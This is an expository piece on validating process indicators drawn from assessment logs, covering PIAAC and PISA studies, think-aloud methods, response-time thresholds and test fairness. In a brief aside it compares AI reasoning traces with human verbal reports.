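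### Picking out the actions that matter

Park and colleagues used item response theory for a different purpose in August 2026. They wanted to know which individual actions are associated with success after taking account of ability and difficulty. Their model, in the form they fitted to the PIAAC data, is

log odds of success = αᵢ + βⱼ + Σ ωⱼₗ Cᵢⱼₗ

The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. The first two terms are the person's ability and the item's easiness. The sum covers every type of action *l* the person performed on the item. C is a number that a neural network computes from the action, its timing and the actions before it, so the same action can count differently early or late. The weight of each action is ω. The starting assumption is that each weight has an even chance of being close to zero, so that the model keeps only actions with good evidence of an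 effect.

The data covered 1,996 Americans and 2,025 action-item combinations. The model selected 126 of the combinations, or 6.2%. Of those 126, 16 were for Party Invitations, including the following.

| Action in Party Invitations | Average effect on log odds of success |
|---|---|
| Confirming that an email should move | +2.24 |
| Dropping an email into Cannot Come | +1.42 |
| Dropping an email into Can Come | +1.36 |
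| Dropping an email into the parent folder | −0.49 |
| Viewing irrelevant email 202 | −0.66 |
| Dragging irrelevant email 201 | −1.36 |

An effect of −1.36 means the odds of success are about a quarter as high. But these effects are associations, and some are nearly true by definition. In another item, CD Tally, people count the blues CDs in a spreadsheet and choose the number from a menu. The action with the largest effect was choosing the correct number, which is the answer itself. Park and colleagues recognise this and put CD Tally among five items where the selected actions are mostly final choices. They place Party Invitations among the items that reveal intermediate steps, although dropping emails into the two folders is also how people answer that item.

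The finding about sorting the CDs by genre is more useful, because sorting is a method rather than an answer. The estimated effect of sorting was 1.38, with a 95% interval from 0.11 to 2.76, so it is fairly clearly positive, but its size is uncertain.

The researchers also tested the selection step on simulated answers. The model ranked an action that mattered above one that didn't about 94% of the time. They generated these answers from the model itself and kept the neural network's numbers fixed, so the test shows that the selection works when the rest of the model is right.

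### From actions back to goals and beliefs

Another approach starts from what people are trying to achieve, whereas the methods so far find patterns in what they do. A Markov decision process describes a task mathematically in terms of its possible situations, the actions available in each, the results of those actions and the rewards for reaching certain results. Here "state" means the situation in the task, such as the position of the pieces in a game, and the person can usually see it.

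From this description, a computer can work out the value Q of each action, which is the total reward a person can expect after taking it. LaMar (2017), in *Markov Decision Process Measurement Model*, uses these values to measure ability. The chance that a person chooses action *a* in state *s* is

P(a | s) = exp(βQ(s, a)) / Σ exp(βQ(s, a′))

The sum covers all the available actions, and β is the person's ability. If two moves are worth 2 points and 1 point, someone with a β of 0 chooses at random and makes the better move 50% of the time. This rises to 73% with a β of 1 and 95% with a β of 3. Near-rational action is the assumption that people make mistakes, but choose better actions more often than worse ones and make large mistakes less often than small ones.

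LaMar applied the model to an educational game and found that its estimates correlated more strongly with scores on a later test than did estimates based on the game's outcomes alone. This is evidence that players' choices contained information about what they had learned.

The original model is slow because it recomputes the values for every level of ability, since a player who will blunder later can expect less from a promising move now. *Reinforcement Learning Measurement Model* (Xu and Ji, 2026) uses one set of values for everyone, which makes larger tasks practical. In logs from the science game AQUALAB, players with higher ability estimates collected more reward and completed more of the tasks.

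Rafferty, LaMar and Griffiths (2012), in *Inferring learners' knowledge from observed actions*, turn the same idea to a different use, which is to infer what a student believes. A student with a false belief may act sensibly given that belief and still fail. The computer works out which actions each possible belief would make likely, then compares these with what the student did:

P(belief | actions) ∝ P(actions | belief) × P(belief)

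Suppose a student wants to warm a room that has two dials, and only the right one controls the heating. The student turns the left dial twice. Assume that 90% of the time, students turn the dial they believe controls the heating, and that both beliefs are equally likely at first. The two actions have a probability of 0.81 if the student believes in the left dial and 0.01 if they believe in the right one, so there is a 99% chance that the student is mistaken. If students followed their beliefs only 60% of the time, the same actions would imply a 69% chance. The confidence of the conclusion therefore depends heavily on how rationally the researcher assumes students act on their beliefs.

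*Diagnosing Algebra Understanding via Inverse Planning* (Rafferty and Griffiths, 2014) applies this method to written algebra, where each line of working is an action. For example, a student might turn 2x + 3 = 7 into 2x = 10. This could be a slip, or the student might believe that a number keeps its sign when it moves across the equals sign. If the same error appears in several equations, the mistaken belief becomes more likely.

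### When people pursue a different goal

The student who turned the left dial twice may have wanted to find out what it did, without holding any false belief. If the researcher has not included that goal in the model, the computer will divide all the probability between the two beliefs and report a misconception. The same problem would arise with the Handball Training students who tested each kind of training alone. They were learning how it worked, and a model that rewarded only progress towards a target could count their best moves as poor ones.

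The ability estimate has a similar weakness. Because β can't be negative, a player who always chooses the move with the lowest value in the model will get an estimate near zero, like someone clicking at random, even if the player is skillfully pursuing another goal. Xu and Ji warn that in LaMar's model, differences in goals, strategy or understanding of the task may be mixed up with ability or show up only as poor fit. A developer reading an AI agent's action log has the same difficulty telling incompetence from the pursuit of an unexpected goal.

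The assumed rewards can greatly change the results. *Models for Understanding Student Thinking using Data from Complex Computerized Science Tasks* (LaMar, 2014) compared versions of the model for a game called Microbes, some with rewards fixed in advance and others with rewards estimated from the data. Over the full sample, estimates from the two kinds of model correlated at −0.43 in one comparison and −0.14 in another. Players who looked more capable under one set of rewards tended to look less capable under the other.

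The estimates from the fixed-reward models also formed two peaks where LaMar had expected one. Either two levels of skill or two groups of players with different aims could produce this pattern. LaMar also ran two of the models on only the players who had bought something in the game, which is one way to exclude people who were not playing as the model assumed.

Another remedy is to estimate both people's ability and how they understood the task. In a food-web exercise that LaMar analysed, students drew arrows between living things such as grass, crickets and lizards. While 54% drew the expected web, 9% drew it with the arrows reversed. A single answer key would mark the second group's arrows wrong even if those students knew what eats what. LaMar's model uses a separate key for each understanding, and estimates which one a student has and how well they apply it. But the researcher has to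 write the keys, so a student who understood the arrows in some third way could still appear to know very little.

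## How do researchers check that a log measure means what they say?

To score the food webs, LaMar had to decide in advance what each arrow meant to the student who drew it. Every process indicator depends on an interpretation like this. Psychometricians check these interpretations through argument-based validation, an approach developed by Michael Kane. They write down each inference that leads from the record to the conclusion, then look for evidence for and against each one.

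### From five seconds to a score

When someone leaves a PIAAC item within five seconds without answering, PIAAC's statisticians treat the item as never reached, so it doesn't count as wrong. They reason that so little time on an item gives no information about the person's skill. This decision depends on four inferences.

Scoring is the inference from log events to an indicator. Here the researcher assumes that the recorded times are right and that nobody can make a real attempt in under five seconds. The second assumption looks safe in most countries, where fewer than 10% of responses this fast contain an answer. But the OECD's *Measuring disengagement in the Survey of Adult Skills* reports that in Spain 34% of them contained an answer and 21% were correct. The OECD found this implausible, could not explain it, and left Spain out of the rest of its analysis.

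Generalization is the inference from how a person behaved on the items they took to how they would behave on similar items under similar conditions. One item may not be enough to support this inference, because someone who skipped it when the phone rang may have worked hard on all the others.

Explanation is the inference from the indicator to the construct. The researcher claims that the person left the item quickly because they weren't trying, but the person may have seen at once that it was too hard.

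The last inference is from the construct to a use, in this case leaving the item out of the score. If the person skipped the item because they couldn't solve it, leaving it out overstates their skill. Kane also lists extrapolation, the inference from performance on a test to performance outside it.

One weak inference undermines the conclusion, however strong the others are. In Ercikan and Pellegrino's *Validation of Score Meaning for the Next Generation of Assessments* (2017), Kane and Robert Mislevy therefore advise researchers to state the interpretation clearly, find its most doubtful assumptions and test those first. If the interpretation survives every reasonable challenge, researchers can accept it until new evidence casts doubt on it. With log data, the most doubtful inference is usually explanation, because a computer records how long someone spends on a page, not how much effort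 they make.

### Two kinds of evidence

You can test a new thermometer by putting it in warm water to see whether the reading rises, or by comparing it with a thermometer you already trust. In 1983 the psychologist Susan Embretson drew a similar distinction for psychological tests.

The first kind of evidence concerns what she called construct representation, the mental processes, strategies and knowledge that a task calls on. If researchers know which features of a task should call for more of some process, they can change those features and see whether the indicator changes as expected. In the Job Search item, time on relevant pages is meant to reflect attention. Goldhammer and colleagues suggest putting the information about fees one click further away, or in a paragraph instead of a list, which should make people spend longer on those pages. If people did, that would be some evidence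 for the interpretation, although an extra page also adds a little time for someone who clicks through it without reading.

The second kind concerns nomothetic span, the network of relationships between a measure and other variables. An indicator should correlate with measures of the same or a similar construct (convergent evidence) and less strongly with measures of different constructs (discriminant evidence). For instance, time on relevant pages should correlate with reading comprehension and motivation. If it correlated just as strongly with slow typing, the researcher would have reason to doubt the indicator.

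Experiments can also test claims about effort. Goldhammer and colleagues propose paying test-takers or raising the stakes. Either should increase engagement, so a good indicator of engagement should change. The OECD describes experiments by Gneezy and colleagues (2017), who offered students in Shanghai and the United States money for doing well, and a significant part of the score gap between the two places disappeared. The result suggests that effort affects scores. To validate a timing indicator, researchers would also need to show that payment reduced the number of very fast responses.

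### Detecting low effort from response times

Rapid guessing means answering so quickly that the test-taker can't have worked on the question. Researchers detect it and rapid skipping by choosing a response-time threshold and classifying anything faster as disengaged. *Test-taking engagement in PIAAC*, a 2016 study led by Goldhammer, compared four ways of setting the threshold.

Two of the four methods use the same threshold for every item, either three or five seconds. This is simple, but some items take much longer to read than others. The third sets a threshold for each item by eye. A graph of response times often has a narrow peak of very fast responses and a broad hump of slower ones, and the researcher puts the threshold in the gap between them. The fourth sets each item's threshold at the time when accuracy first exceeds chance. For most PIAAC items chance is zero, because people have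 to type a number, highlight text or click on part of the screen, and a quick guess is almost never right. If nobody who spends less than six seconds on such an item gets it right, and some people who spend six seconds do, the threshold is six seconds.

If a threshold works, engaged responses should be correct far more often than chance, and disengaged ones about as often as chance. The table gives the average percentage correct in the first round of PIAAC (2012), with engaged responses first and disengaged ones second.

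| Threshold | Literacy | Numeracy | Problem solving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five seconds | 55 / 2 | 64 / 9 | 40 / 0 |
| Three seconds | 55 / 1 | 63 / 4 | 40 / 0 |
| Set by eye | 56 / 2 | 63 / 7 | 43 / 1 |
| Set by accuracy | 56 / 0 | 63 / 0 | 43 / 0 |

Researchers set a response-time threshold by eye to separate engaged from disengaged responses. On problem-solving items, 43% of engaged responses were correct, compared with 1% of disengaged ones. The threshold did not guarantee this difference, because the researchers set it from the times alone. Independent raters also set such thresholds consistently, which supports the scoring inference.

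The accuracy method appears to do best, with 0% correct in every domain, because it places the threshold at the point where correct answers begin, which leaves hardly any in the disengaged group. Goldhammer and colleagues acknowledge that this is part of the indicator's design. The other figure is also partly built in, since removing only wrong answers always raises the percentage correct among the remaining responses.

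Even the 1% is weaker evidence of low effort than it looks, because most people who move on from a PIAAC item within a few seconds leave it blank, and a blank can't be correct whatever the reason for it. The low figure does show that these responses contain almost no information about skill.

Another check uses overall proficiency. More proficient people should be right more often when they are engaged but not when they are disengaged, because someone who isn't trying isn't using their skill. On the literacy item that Goldhammer and colleagues show, this held for every method except the five-second rule. Under that rule, more proficient people did better even in the "disengaged" group, which suggests that some of them had read the item quickly and answered it properly. The accuracy method passes this check automatically too, because its disengaged group has no correct answers at any level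 of proficiency.

The best evidence about effort comes from the design of PIAAC, which randomly assigned people to get an item in either the first or the second half of the test. The OECD compared the two groups using its own version of the accuracy method, which sets the threshold for disengagement at the time when the estimated chance of success passes 10%, with a minimum of five seconds. Disengagement from the same item was 1 to 10 percentage points more common in the second half. On items that people could solve in under 20 seconds, it was about twice as common in the second half as in the first.

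Because the assignment was random, the difference can't be due to different kinds of people getting the items late. It fits the idea that people tire and stop trying, but the OECD points out that it also fits "rational skipping", in which people get faster at recognising items they can't solve and move on.

Rational skipping probably explains only part of the measured disengagement. Among people with high literacy scores, fewer than 2% in Austria, Finland and Norway counted as disengaged, compared with more than 10% in the Slovak Republic. The OECD argues that people this proficient have little need to skip. However, PIAAC gives harder items to people who do well, so even they will meet some they can't solve.

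The scoring rule needs to distinguish items skipped through lack of effort from items skipped because they were too hard, since only the second kind of skip is evidence about a person's skill. For some other purposes the difference doesn't matter. For example, a researcher removing responses that are uninformative about reading speed can discard the fast ones either way.

Indicators of engagement also disagree with one another. The OECD's *Developing measures of engagement in PISA* compared several, using data from 2012, 2015 and 2018, and found little consistency among them, except that rapid guessing on the test was associated with leaving questions blank in the questionnaire. If they all measured the same construct, they should agree more than this. Rapid guessing also depends on the type of question. *Item characteristics and test-taker disengagement in PISA*, which analysed almost 500,000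 students, found it mainly on simple multiple-choice questions. A student who has lost interest can click an option in a second, but can't fake a written answer as quickly. A low rate of rapid guessing on a test with few multiple-choice questions is therefore poor evidence that everyone was trying.

### Readers who check their sources

Response time is a crude indicator because many things affect it. In *Validating process variables of sourcing in an assessment of multiple document comprehension*, Hahnel, Kroehne and colleagues (2019) studied a more specific behaviour called sourcing, or considering where a document comes from and what its author intended. They gave 310 students at two German universities sets of two or three documents on a topic, with questions that required comparing the documents.

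On an ordinary page, a log can't show whether a reader glanced at the author's name, so the test's designers put the information about each source on a separate page that students could open only by clicking a button. The researchers defined three indicators based on when a student clicked.

Proactive sourcing meant opening the source during the first 10% of the time spent on a document, as a reader might do to learn what to expect. Repeated sourcing meant opening the same source more than once, perhaps to remember who had made which claim. Task-related sourcing meant going from a question to a document and then to its source, with at most ten seconds on the document. This sequence was meant to show that the question had prompted the student to check the source.

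The interpretations led to different predictions. If students return to a source to sort out who said what, they should return more often when there are more documents or the documents contradict each other. If they look before reading, neither should matter. The table compares the predictions with the results. An effect counts as found if it was statistically significant.

| Possible effect | Proactive | Repeated | Task-related |
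|---|---|---|---|
| More common among students who understand multiple documents better | Expected, found | Expected, found | Expected, found |
| More common among students with better school grades, at equal comprehension | Expected, found | Not expected, not found | Not expected, not found |
| More common with three documents than two | Not expected, not found | Expected, found | Not expected, not found |
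| More common with more contradictions | Not expected, not found | Expected, found | Not expected, not found |
| More common with more questions about sources | Not expected, not found | Expected, not found | Expected, not found |
| Varies with the order of the material | Not expected, found | Not expected, found | Not expected, found |

The first two rows are evidence of nomothetic span, and the next three concern construct representation. Repeated sourcing showed all the predicted effects but one. A third document raised the log odds of repeated sourcing by 1.56, which makes the odds almost five times as high. Questions about sources did not have the predicted effect. Hahnel and colleagues suggest that this may be a side effect of the test's design, since the designers had mostly written the contradictions in order to ask about them.

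The same prediction failed for task-related sourcing, and the researchers judged that failure more harshly. They had defined this indicator as a response to questions, so a link with questions about sources was the main evidence it needed. They advise against interpreting it until someone improves the definition, and suspect that the ten-second limit was too generous. Treating the two failures differently is reasonable, because repeated sourcing had other evidence in its favour. But the researchers explained the failure for repeated sourcing only after seeing it, so their explanation still needs to be tested.

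The researchers had also predicted that the order of the material would make no difference, but it did for all three indicators. Students generally opened sources more often in later sets, perhaps because they had warmed up or learned that sources were useful. The researchers don't think this directly threatens their interpretation, but it means the same student could look like a careless reader in the first set and a careful one in the third.

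Another reason for caution is that the test had only six sets of documents, so the comparison between two and three documents is also a comparison between two sets and four others on different topics. The estimated effect of contradictions was 0.91 for repeated sourcing (standard error 0.41) and 0.60 for proactive sourcing (standard error 0.47). These estimates are too uncertain to show that contradictions affect the two behaviours differently, or that they have no effect on proactive sourcing.

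The link with comprehension may also be partly built in, much like the accuracy method's 0%. Students can't answer some questions in the comprehension test correctly without opening a source, so those who never open one lose marks. Hahnel and colleagues recommend measuring comprehension with a separate test.

### Asking people to think aloud

Neither kind of evidence shows what a particular student was thinking when they clicked. Hahnel and colleagues concede that a student might have opened a source early out of curiosity. Researchers can ask students why they clicked, but students may not know.

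In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people often can't report the causes of their own behaviour. In one study, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and tended to choose the pair on the far right. None gave its position as a reason, and when the researchers asked about it, almost all denied that it had mattered. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people in such cases offer a plausible theory of why someone would make that choice, rather than observing their own reasoning.

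Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon replied in *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980) that the accuracy of verbal reports depends on how you ask for them. They proposed that people who think aloud put into words the information they are attending to in short-term memory. On this account, a report can be accurate about what someone was thinking even if that person doesn't know what caused the thought. The shoppers' position bias would not appear in such a report, because they never attended to it.

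Jacqueline Leighton sets out the resulting conditions in a chapter of Ercikan and Pellegrino's book:

- People should speak while they solve the problem. Someone who says afterwards "I set up an equation and solved it" has given a summary, which may be a theory about what they did.
- The researcher should not ask for explanations. Apart from the initial instructions, almost the only permissible prompt is a reminder to keep talking, given after about ten seconds of silence.
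- The task should be moderately difficult, so that people have to work through it in a way they can put into words.
- The researcher should write down the expected steps beforehand and compare the reports with them.

These conditions apply to reports of problem solving. Researchers who want to know whether people understand a text can ask follow-up questions, including afterwards.

*Gathering Response Process Data for a Problem-Solving Measure through Whole-Class Think Alouds* (Bostic, Sondergeld and colleagues, 2021) describes a typical think-aloud session. A child of about eight sits in a quiet room with a researcher and does a practice problem, then reads each new problem aloud and talks while solving it. If the child looks thoughtful but says nothing, the researcher reminds them to share their ideas. Even this light procedure may affect what children say. Children who did the exercise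 as a whole class solved the problems about as well as those who did it alone with a researcher, but they needed fewer reminders and said they felt more comfortable.

Badly designed studies can make people's reports of their own thinking look less accurate than they are. Leighton describes a disputed 1962 card-sorting experiment in which the rules people stated seemed unrelated to how they sorted the cards. A year later, Dulany and O'Connell showed that the participants had misunderstood the rules. After the researchers clarified the rules, people correctly described the one they were following in all but 11 of 34,408 trials. However, sorting cards by a stated rule is among the easiest tasks to report on.

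Talking may also change how people think. Mark Fox, Ericsson and Ryan Best tested this in a 2011 meta-analysis, *Do Procedures for Verbal Reporting of Thinking Have to Be Reactive?* They combined 94 studies, with almost 3,500 participants, that compared people who talked with people who worked in silence. Thinking aloud had no detectable effect on performance, with an average correlation of −0.03. But performance improved when researchers asked people to describe or explain their thoughts, which is good evidence for the ban on asking for explanations.

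However, all the procedures tended to slow people down, which is a problem when checking a log measure based on time. If someone spends 60 seconds on an item while talking, part of that time is speech, so a time threshold set using silent test-takers may not apply. The meta-analysis also can't show that reports are complete, because people could perform as they would in silence and still leave out most of what they were thinking.

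Comparing speech with behaviour is most useful when researchers have predicted both. Kane and Mislevy describe a 1998 study in which Katz and colleagues asked architects and architecture students to work on simulated design problems on a computer. The researchers had listed the skills each problem should require, and used the list to infer from people's solutions which skills they had mastered. They also asked some participants to think aloud and coded what they said with the same list. In 71% of cases, people's speech was consistent with the skills the researchers had assumed.

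This supports the scoring model, though the figure is hard to judge without knowing how often speech and model would match by chance. The study also compared students, interns and practising architects. The groups differed in "understanding" and "solving", at a lenient significance level of 0.10, but not in "checking", possibly because the problems gave people too few chances to show that they were checking.

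Katz and colleagues compared speech with the skills each whole problem required. A stricter test would match each remark with the click made at the same moment. Carpenter, Just and Shell came closer to this in 1990 by recording speech and eye movements while people solved visual pattern puzzles. Both records suggested that successful solvers found and checked the rules one at a time. A similar recording of someone working on Party Invitations could show whether they spent the first 32 seconds reading, planning or looking for the mouse.

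### Which conditions does a reasoning trace meet?

A model's reasoning trace meets the timing condition because the model writes it before the final answer. If a user later asks the model how it reached that answer, the reply is a retrospective report, and Nisbett and Wilson's doubts apply to it directly.

Whether a model has been asked to explain itself depends on the prompt and the training. People who think aloud in a study aren't rewarded for sounding sensible. A developer who tells a model to justify each step, or rewards it for steps that look right, has asked for the kind of explanation that Ericsson and Simon warned against. Whether the condition about difficulty is met depends on the question. A model may be able to answer an easy question without using its trace, and the trace is then little evidence of how it reached the answer. Researchers can always write down the expected steps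 in advance, as they can with people.

Thinking aloud is useful partly because it leaves people's performance unchanged, so the reports are also evidence about people who work in silence. Models, however, tend to do better on hard problems when they write a reasoning trace, so the trace is poor evidence of how the same model answers without one. This isn't a problem if the researcher wants to understand the model as it normally works, with its trace.

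The biggest difference is in the theory behind the method. Ericsson and Simon argued that speech should match thought because people can voice whatever is in their short-term memory. A model also uses its trace as a kind of memory, but nobody has a comparable reason to expect the trace to describe the computation inside the network. The model may have been influenced by something it never wrote down, like the shoppers who chose the stockings on the right.

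## Why can the same behaviour mean different things?

A measure can pass its checks on one kind of task or with one group of people and still mislead elsewhere. Time on task, which runs from when someone first sees a task to when they finish it, is the best-studied example. People who take a long time may be working carefully, which should produce more right answers, or struggling, which should produce fewer.

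### Time on task

Goldhammer, Naumann and colleagues (2014), in *The time on task effect in reading and problem solving*, tested both predictions on 1,020 German adults who took a trial version of PIAAC without a time limit. On reading tasks, longer times went with wrong answers. On problem-solving tasks, they went with right answers. For person *p* and task *i*, the model is

log odds of success = β₀ + sₚ + eᵢ + (β₁ + cᵢ) × tₚᵢ

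Here β₀ is a constant, *s* is the person's skill, *e* is the task's easiness and *t* is the logarithm of the time spent. β₁ is the average effect of time, and *c* adjusts that effect for each task. Without this adjustment, the model would not separate slow people from slow tasks. Hard tasks take longer and produce more wrong answers, so spending more time would seem harmful even if working slowly made no one less accurate.

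The estimate of β₁ was −0.61 in reading and +0.56 in problem solving. If the logarithm is natural, taking twice as long as an equally skilled person on an average task is associated with odds of success that are about a third lower in reading and nearly 50% higher in problem solving.

Goldhammer and colleagues attribute the difference to how much of the work people can do automatically. Practised readers recognise words and follow sentences with little effort, so a slow answer suggests something went wrong. Planning a search through several websites needs deliberate thought, and people who take their time are more likely to complete every step.

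If this is right, the effect of time should also depend on how hard the task is and how skilled the person is. A fuller version of the model, which also adjusts the effect for each person, supports this. The table shows the estimated effect of time for contrasting cases that the researchers chose as illustrations.

| | Skilled person, easy task | Less skilled person, hard task |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | −1.90 | +0.55 |
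| Problem solving | −0.62 | +1.69 |

Taking a long time is a bad sign when a good reader has an easy text, but a mildly good sign when a poor reader has a hard one. This is a problem for anyone estimating skill from time, because they need to know something about the reader's skill before they can interpret the time.

Difficulty may also explain part of the contrast between reading and problem solving. The average chance of success was 65% on the reading tasks and 33% on the problem-solving tasks.

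These results don't show that hurrying would make people read better. Good pianists play a difficult passage faster than beginners do, yet a pianist who slows down will usually play it more accurately. The researchers did not assign anyone to work quickly or slowly, so they don't claim that time caused success. They also point out that motivated people may both take longer and think harder.

Total time also doesn't show what people spent it on. For the Job Search item, Goldhammer and colleagues split the time 182 people spent into time on each page. Total time had no significant relationship with success, but more time on the two correct sites was associated with success (+0.96), and more time on the search results page was associated with failure (−1.78).

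This supports using time on relevant pages as an indicator of attention to the right information. But part of the positive effect may arise simply because people who never opened the two sites spent no time on them and had little reason to bookmark them. The length of an AI model's reasoning trace is similarly ambiguous, because the model may be checking its work or repeating itself without making progress.

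### Too little and too much

The effect of time can also change direction within a single kind of task. In *Understanding students' performance in a computer-based assessment of complex problem solving*, Greiff, Niepel and colleagues (2016) studied 1,476 Finnish ninth-graders and found that those who spent too little or too much time tended to perform poorly. In this pattern, called an inverted U, performance rises with time and then falls. A straight line fitted to such data may show little or no effect because the rise and fall partly cancel out.

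Students who intervened in the system very often also tended to do worse. Those who sometimes watched it without interfering did better. Watching is how a student would find out whether the values in a task like Handball Training change on their own, though it can look like idleness. These results held after the researchers accounted for whether students varied one thing at a time.

A much larger study, *Using process data to explain group differences in complex problem solving* (Eichmann, Goldhammer and colleagues, 2020), analysed the logs of 81,039 students in 42 countries who took the 2012 PISA problem-solving test. In every country, students who clicked more tended to solve more of the tasks.

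The two results may be compatible. A student who barely touches a simulated ticket machine can't buy a ticket, so in PISA very low activity almost guarantees failure. In 2014 Johannes Naumann and others found that success in PIAAC data rose with the number of actions until about 1.5 standard deviations above the average, then fell, which would fit both studies.

### Differences between groups

Eichmann and colleagues wanted to know whether behaviour could explain why boys did better than girls on these tasks. They counted each student's exploration steps, meaning clicks beyond the shortest route to a correct solution. If the shortest route is A, D, E, F, a student who clicks A, D, E, F, G, H has taken two exploration steps.

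They then used mediation analysis, which divides a gap between groups into a part linked to some behaviour and a remainder. Among students with equal reading scores, girls scored 0.28 standardised units lower than boys. The part linked to exploration was −0.23, and the remainder was −0.03, which was not significantly different from zero. These figures don't add up exactly because each is a separate average across countries.

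Eichmann and colleagues conclude that behaviour can fully explain the gap. But in their text they report a p-value of 0.077 for the part linked to exploration, which is above the usual cut-off of 0.05. This may be a misprint, because the same value appears for a different effect. When they used the total number of clicks instead, the part of the gap linked to clicks was −0.19 and clearly significant, but a gap of −0.08 remained.

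Even a complete statistical explanation would not settle whether the test is fair. These tasks hide some of the information at the start, so exploring is arguably part of the skill PISA is meant to measure. If so, the gap is a real difference in problem solving. But girls may have explored less because they were more reluctant to risk a mistake during a test. The gap would then partly reflect attitudes to risk, which the test is not meant to measure (construct-irrelevant variance). The click counts would be the same in either case, and they include deliberate experiments and aimless clicks without distinction.

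Exploration did not explain why students with a migration background (defined as having two parents born abroad) scored lower. These students explored about as much as others on average, and in 11 countries they scored higher than others. Philipp Sonnleitner and others had earlier found that students with a migration background explored more than their classmates but still performed worse. They suggested that these students had trouble turning what they found into knowledge they could state. An analyst who took exploration as a sign of skill would have overestimated how well these students performed.

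### Disability and neurodiversity

Zumbo and colleagues raise a similar concern about disability and neurodiversity, the natural variation in how people's brains work. People with dyslexia tend to take longer to read, particularly when a sentence is ambiguous. The performance of people with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) varies from moment to moment, even when they have mastered the skill. An analyst who uses response times to detect low effort could misread both patterns.

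Zumbo and colleagues also criticise studies that put all disabled test-takers into one group. People with ADHD are easily distracted, whereas autistic people tend to fixate on a single task, so an average of the two groups could describe neither. Disability is also common, affecting about 21% of people in the United Kingdom.

Zumbo and colleagues base their argument on other people's research, much of it done in laboratories. They don't estimate how many people a given time threshold would misclassify, so the size of the problem in a test such as PIAAC remains unknown.

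### Finding unfair items

To find items that are unfair to a group, test designers usually start with the scores. Hwangbo and colleagues describe a standard method, the Mantel-Haenszel procedure, which first sorts people into bands by ability. It then combines the results from all the bands:

α = Σ(C₁I₂ / N) / Σ(I₁C₂ / N)

C and I are the numbers of correct and incorrect answers in groups 1 and 2, and N is the number of people in the band. If the item treats both groups equally, α should be close to 1. The invented results below are for a drag-and-drop item.

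| Ability band | Younger adults, right / wrong | Older adults, right / wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Lower | 40 / 60 | 25 / 75 |
| Higher | 80 / 20 | 70 / 30 |

Each band has 200 people, so α is (15 + 12) / (7.5 + 7), or about 1.9. The odds of success are nearly twice as high for younger adults as for equally able older adults.

This is a reason to inspect the item, but it doesn't explain the difference. The coordinates from multidimensional scaling can help explain it. Researchers add them to the model of success one at a time, each time choosing whichever most reduces the difference between the groups. If a coordinate that reflects dragging removes most of the difference, designers could let people move emails with a menu instead. Hwangbo and colleagues caution that this stepwise selection can be unstable, so designers should confirm the explanation by testing the revised item.

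Researchers have also used the same logic to compare response times between students who were still learning English and those who were not. Zumbo and colleagues welcome the idea but say it is unclear whether response times behave enough like scores for the method to work the same way.

### Cleaning the log

All these comparisons depend on decisions researchers make before analysis. A raw log may not record each of a person's actions exactly once and in order. Hwangbo and colleagues describe several problems in PIAAC logs.

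If the testing software restarts in the middle of a task, its clock goes back to zero. Suppose someone first acts at 40 seconds, then the software restarts and records the next action at 6 seconds. A researcher who sorts the entries by time will put the second action first, and the person will appear to have started work after 6 seconds instead of 40.

Hwangbo and colleagues correct this by placing the restart at the time of the previous action plus half the recorded time of the next one, which here gives 43 seconds. They then add 43 seconds to the later times, so the second action moves to 49 seconds. This restores the order, but the exact times depend on a convention because the log doesn't show how long the interruption lasted.

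Duplicate entries also require judgment. Two identical clicks with the same timestamp are probably one click recorded twice, but two identical keystrokes with the same timestamp may be real typing, so deleting them could remove part of what the person wrote.

A single action may also produce several log entries. In the Party Invitations log, moving one email produced four. Researchers can merge all entries that fall within a short interval, or write a rule for each known combination. Merging by interval is quicker, but the choice of interval is partly arbitrary and may suit one task better than another.

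Hwangbo and colleagues say that such choices can substantially change later results, though they don't measure by how much. They also tested whether language models could write the cleaning code. In most cases, the models' code produced the same output as the researchers' code in more than 99% of cells. The lowest figure was 88%, because of small differences in the recorded times. A close match shows that a model followed the researchers' rules, but those rules could still be wrong.

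Cleaning the data can't fix every problem. Eichmann and colleagues had to leave out 11 of the 27 PISA tasks they wanted to study. In some, the log had ambiguous labels for clicks or lacked the text that students typed. In others, the software limited the number of clicks or stopped the task as soon as the student reached the solution, which cut exploration short. Their findings about boys and girls therefore rest on the other 16 tasks.

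A recording fault can also look like behaviour. Provasnik describes an item in the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a United States school test, that large numbers of students seemed to have skipped. They had answered it, but the system had failed to save their answers properly. NAEP's staff recovered the answers from the log files. Without those files, the staff might have concluded that the students had not tried.

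### Detectors that fail on new students

An indicator may work well for the people whose data researchers used to develop it and fail for others. Ocumpaugh, Baker and colleagues (2014), in *Population validity for educational data mining models*, tested this with affect detectors, which are programs that infer students' emotional states from data such as their clicks. They built detectors for four emotional states, using data from urban, suburban and rural students in the north-eastern United States who all used the same mathematics software.

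Detectors trained mainly on one of these groups did not work on the others. Kappa measures how well a detector agrees with the correct labels, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement. An extended abstract of the research reports an average kappa of 0.27, which is modest, for new students from the same group and 0.003 for students from a different group.

Training on all three groups helped but did not solve the problem. The detectors transferred better between urban and suburban students than to rural students. A developer who tested a detector only on new students from the same group would have missed the failure.

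But some detectors do work across different groups of students. Jensen, Hutt and D'Mello (2019) trained a similar detector on data from 69,174 students who used an online mathematics platform for a whole school year. They grouped the students by demographics and by platform use. Models trained on one group worked about as well on the others, and training a separate model for each group helped only slightly.

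The much larger sample may have helped, but the studies also used different software and divided students differently, so comparing them can't show whether it did. Developers still need to test a detector on each new population, even if it worked well elsewhere.

### The dispute over "aberrant" responses

Psychometricians often call a response aberrant when it doesn't fit their model of how people should answer. They have long disagreed about whether to look for the cause in the person or in the test.

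In 1946 Lee Cronbach described response sets, tendencies such as guessing or rushing that lead people to answer differently when the same content appears in another form. He wanted to remove the test features that caused them. In 1957 Berg proposed instead that unusual answers were signs of an abnormal personality, writing that "test item content isn't important; the deviant responses are".

Maddox and Zumbo (2026), in *Re-interpreting aberrant responses in educational and psychological assessments*, argue that later research has followed Berg more than Cronbach. The labels they found for test-takers include "lazy", "mischievous" and "sleeping", and they worry that automated systems will attach such labels to people without adequate checks. They also found almost no discussion in this literature of disability as a possible cause of unusual responses.

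They accept that process data can reveal cheating and lack of effort, but they want strong evidence before anyone draws that conclusion. They propose that researchers first record that a response was unusual, without naming a cause, and then investigate possible causes, including the design of the item, tiredness and the conditions in the room. Designers could then use unusual responses as evidence about how people engage with a test, and improve it.

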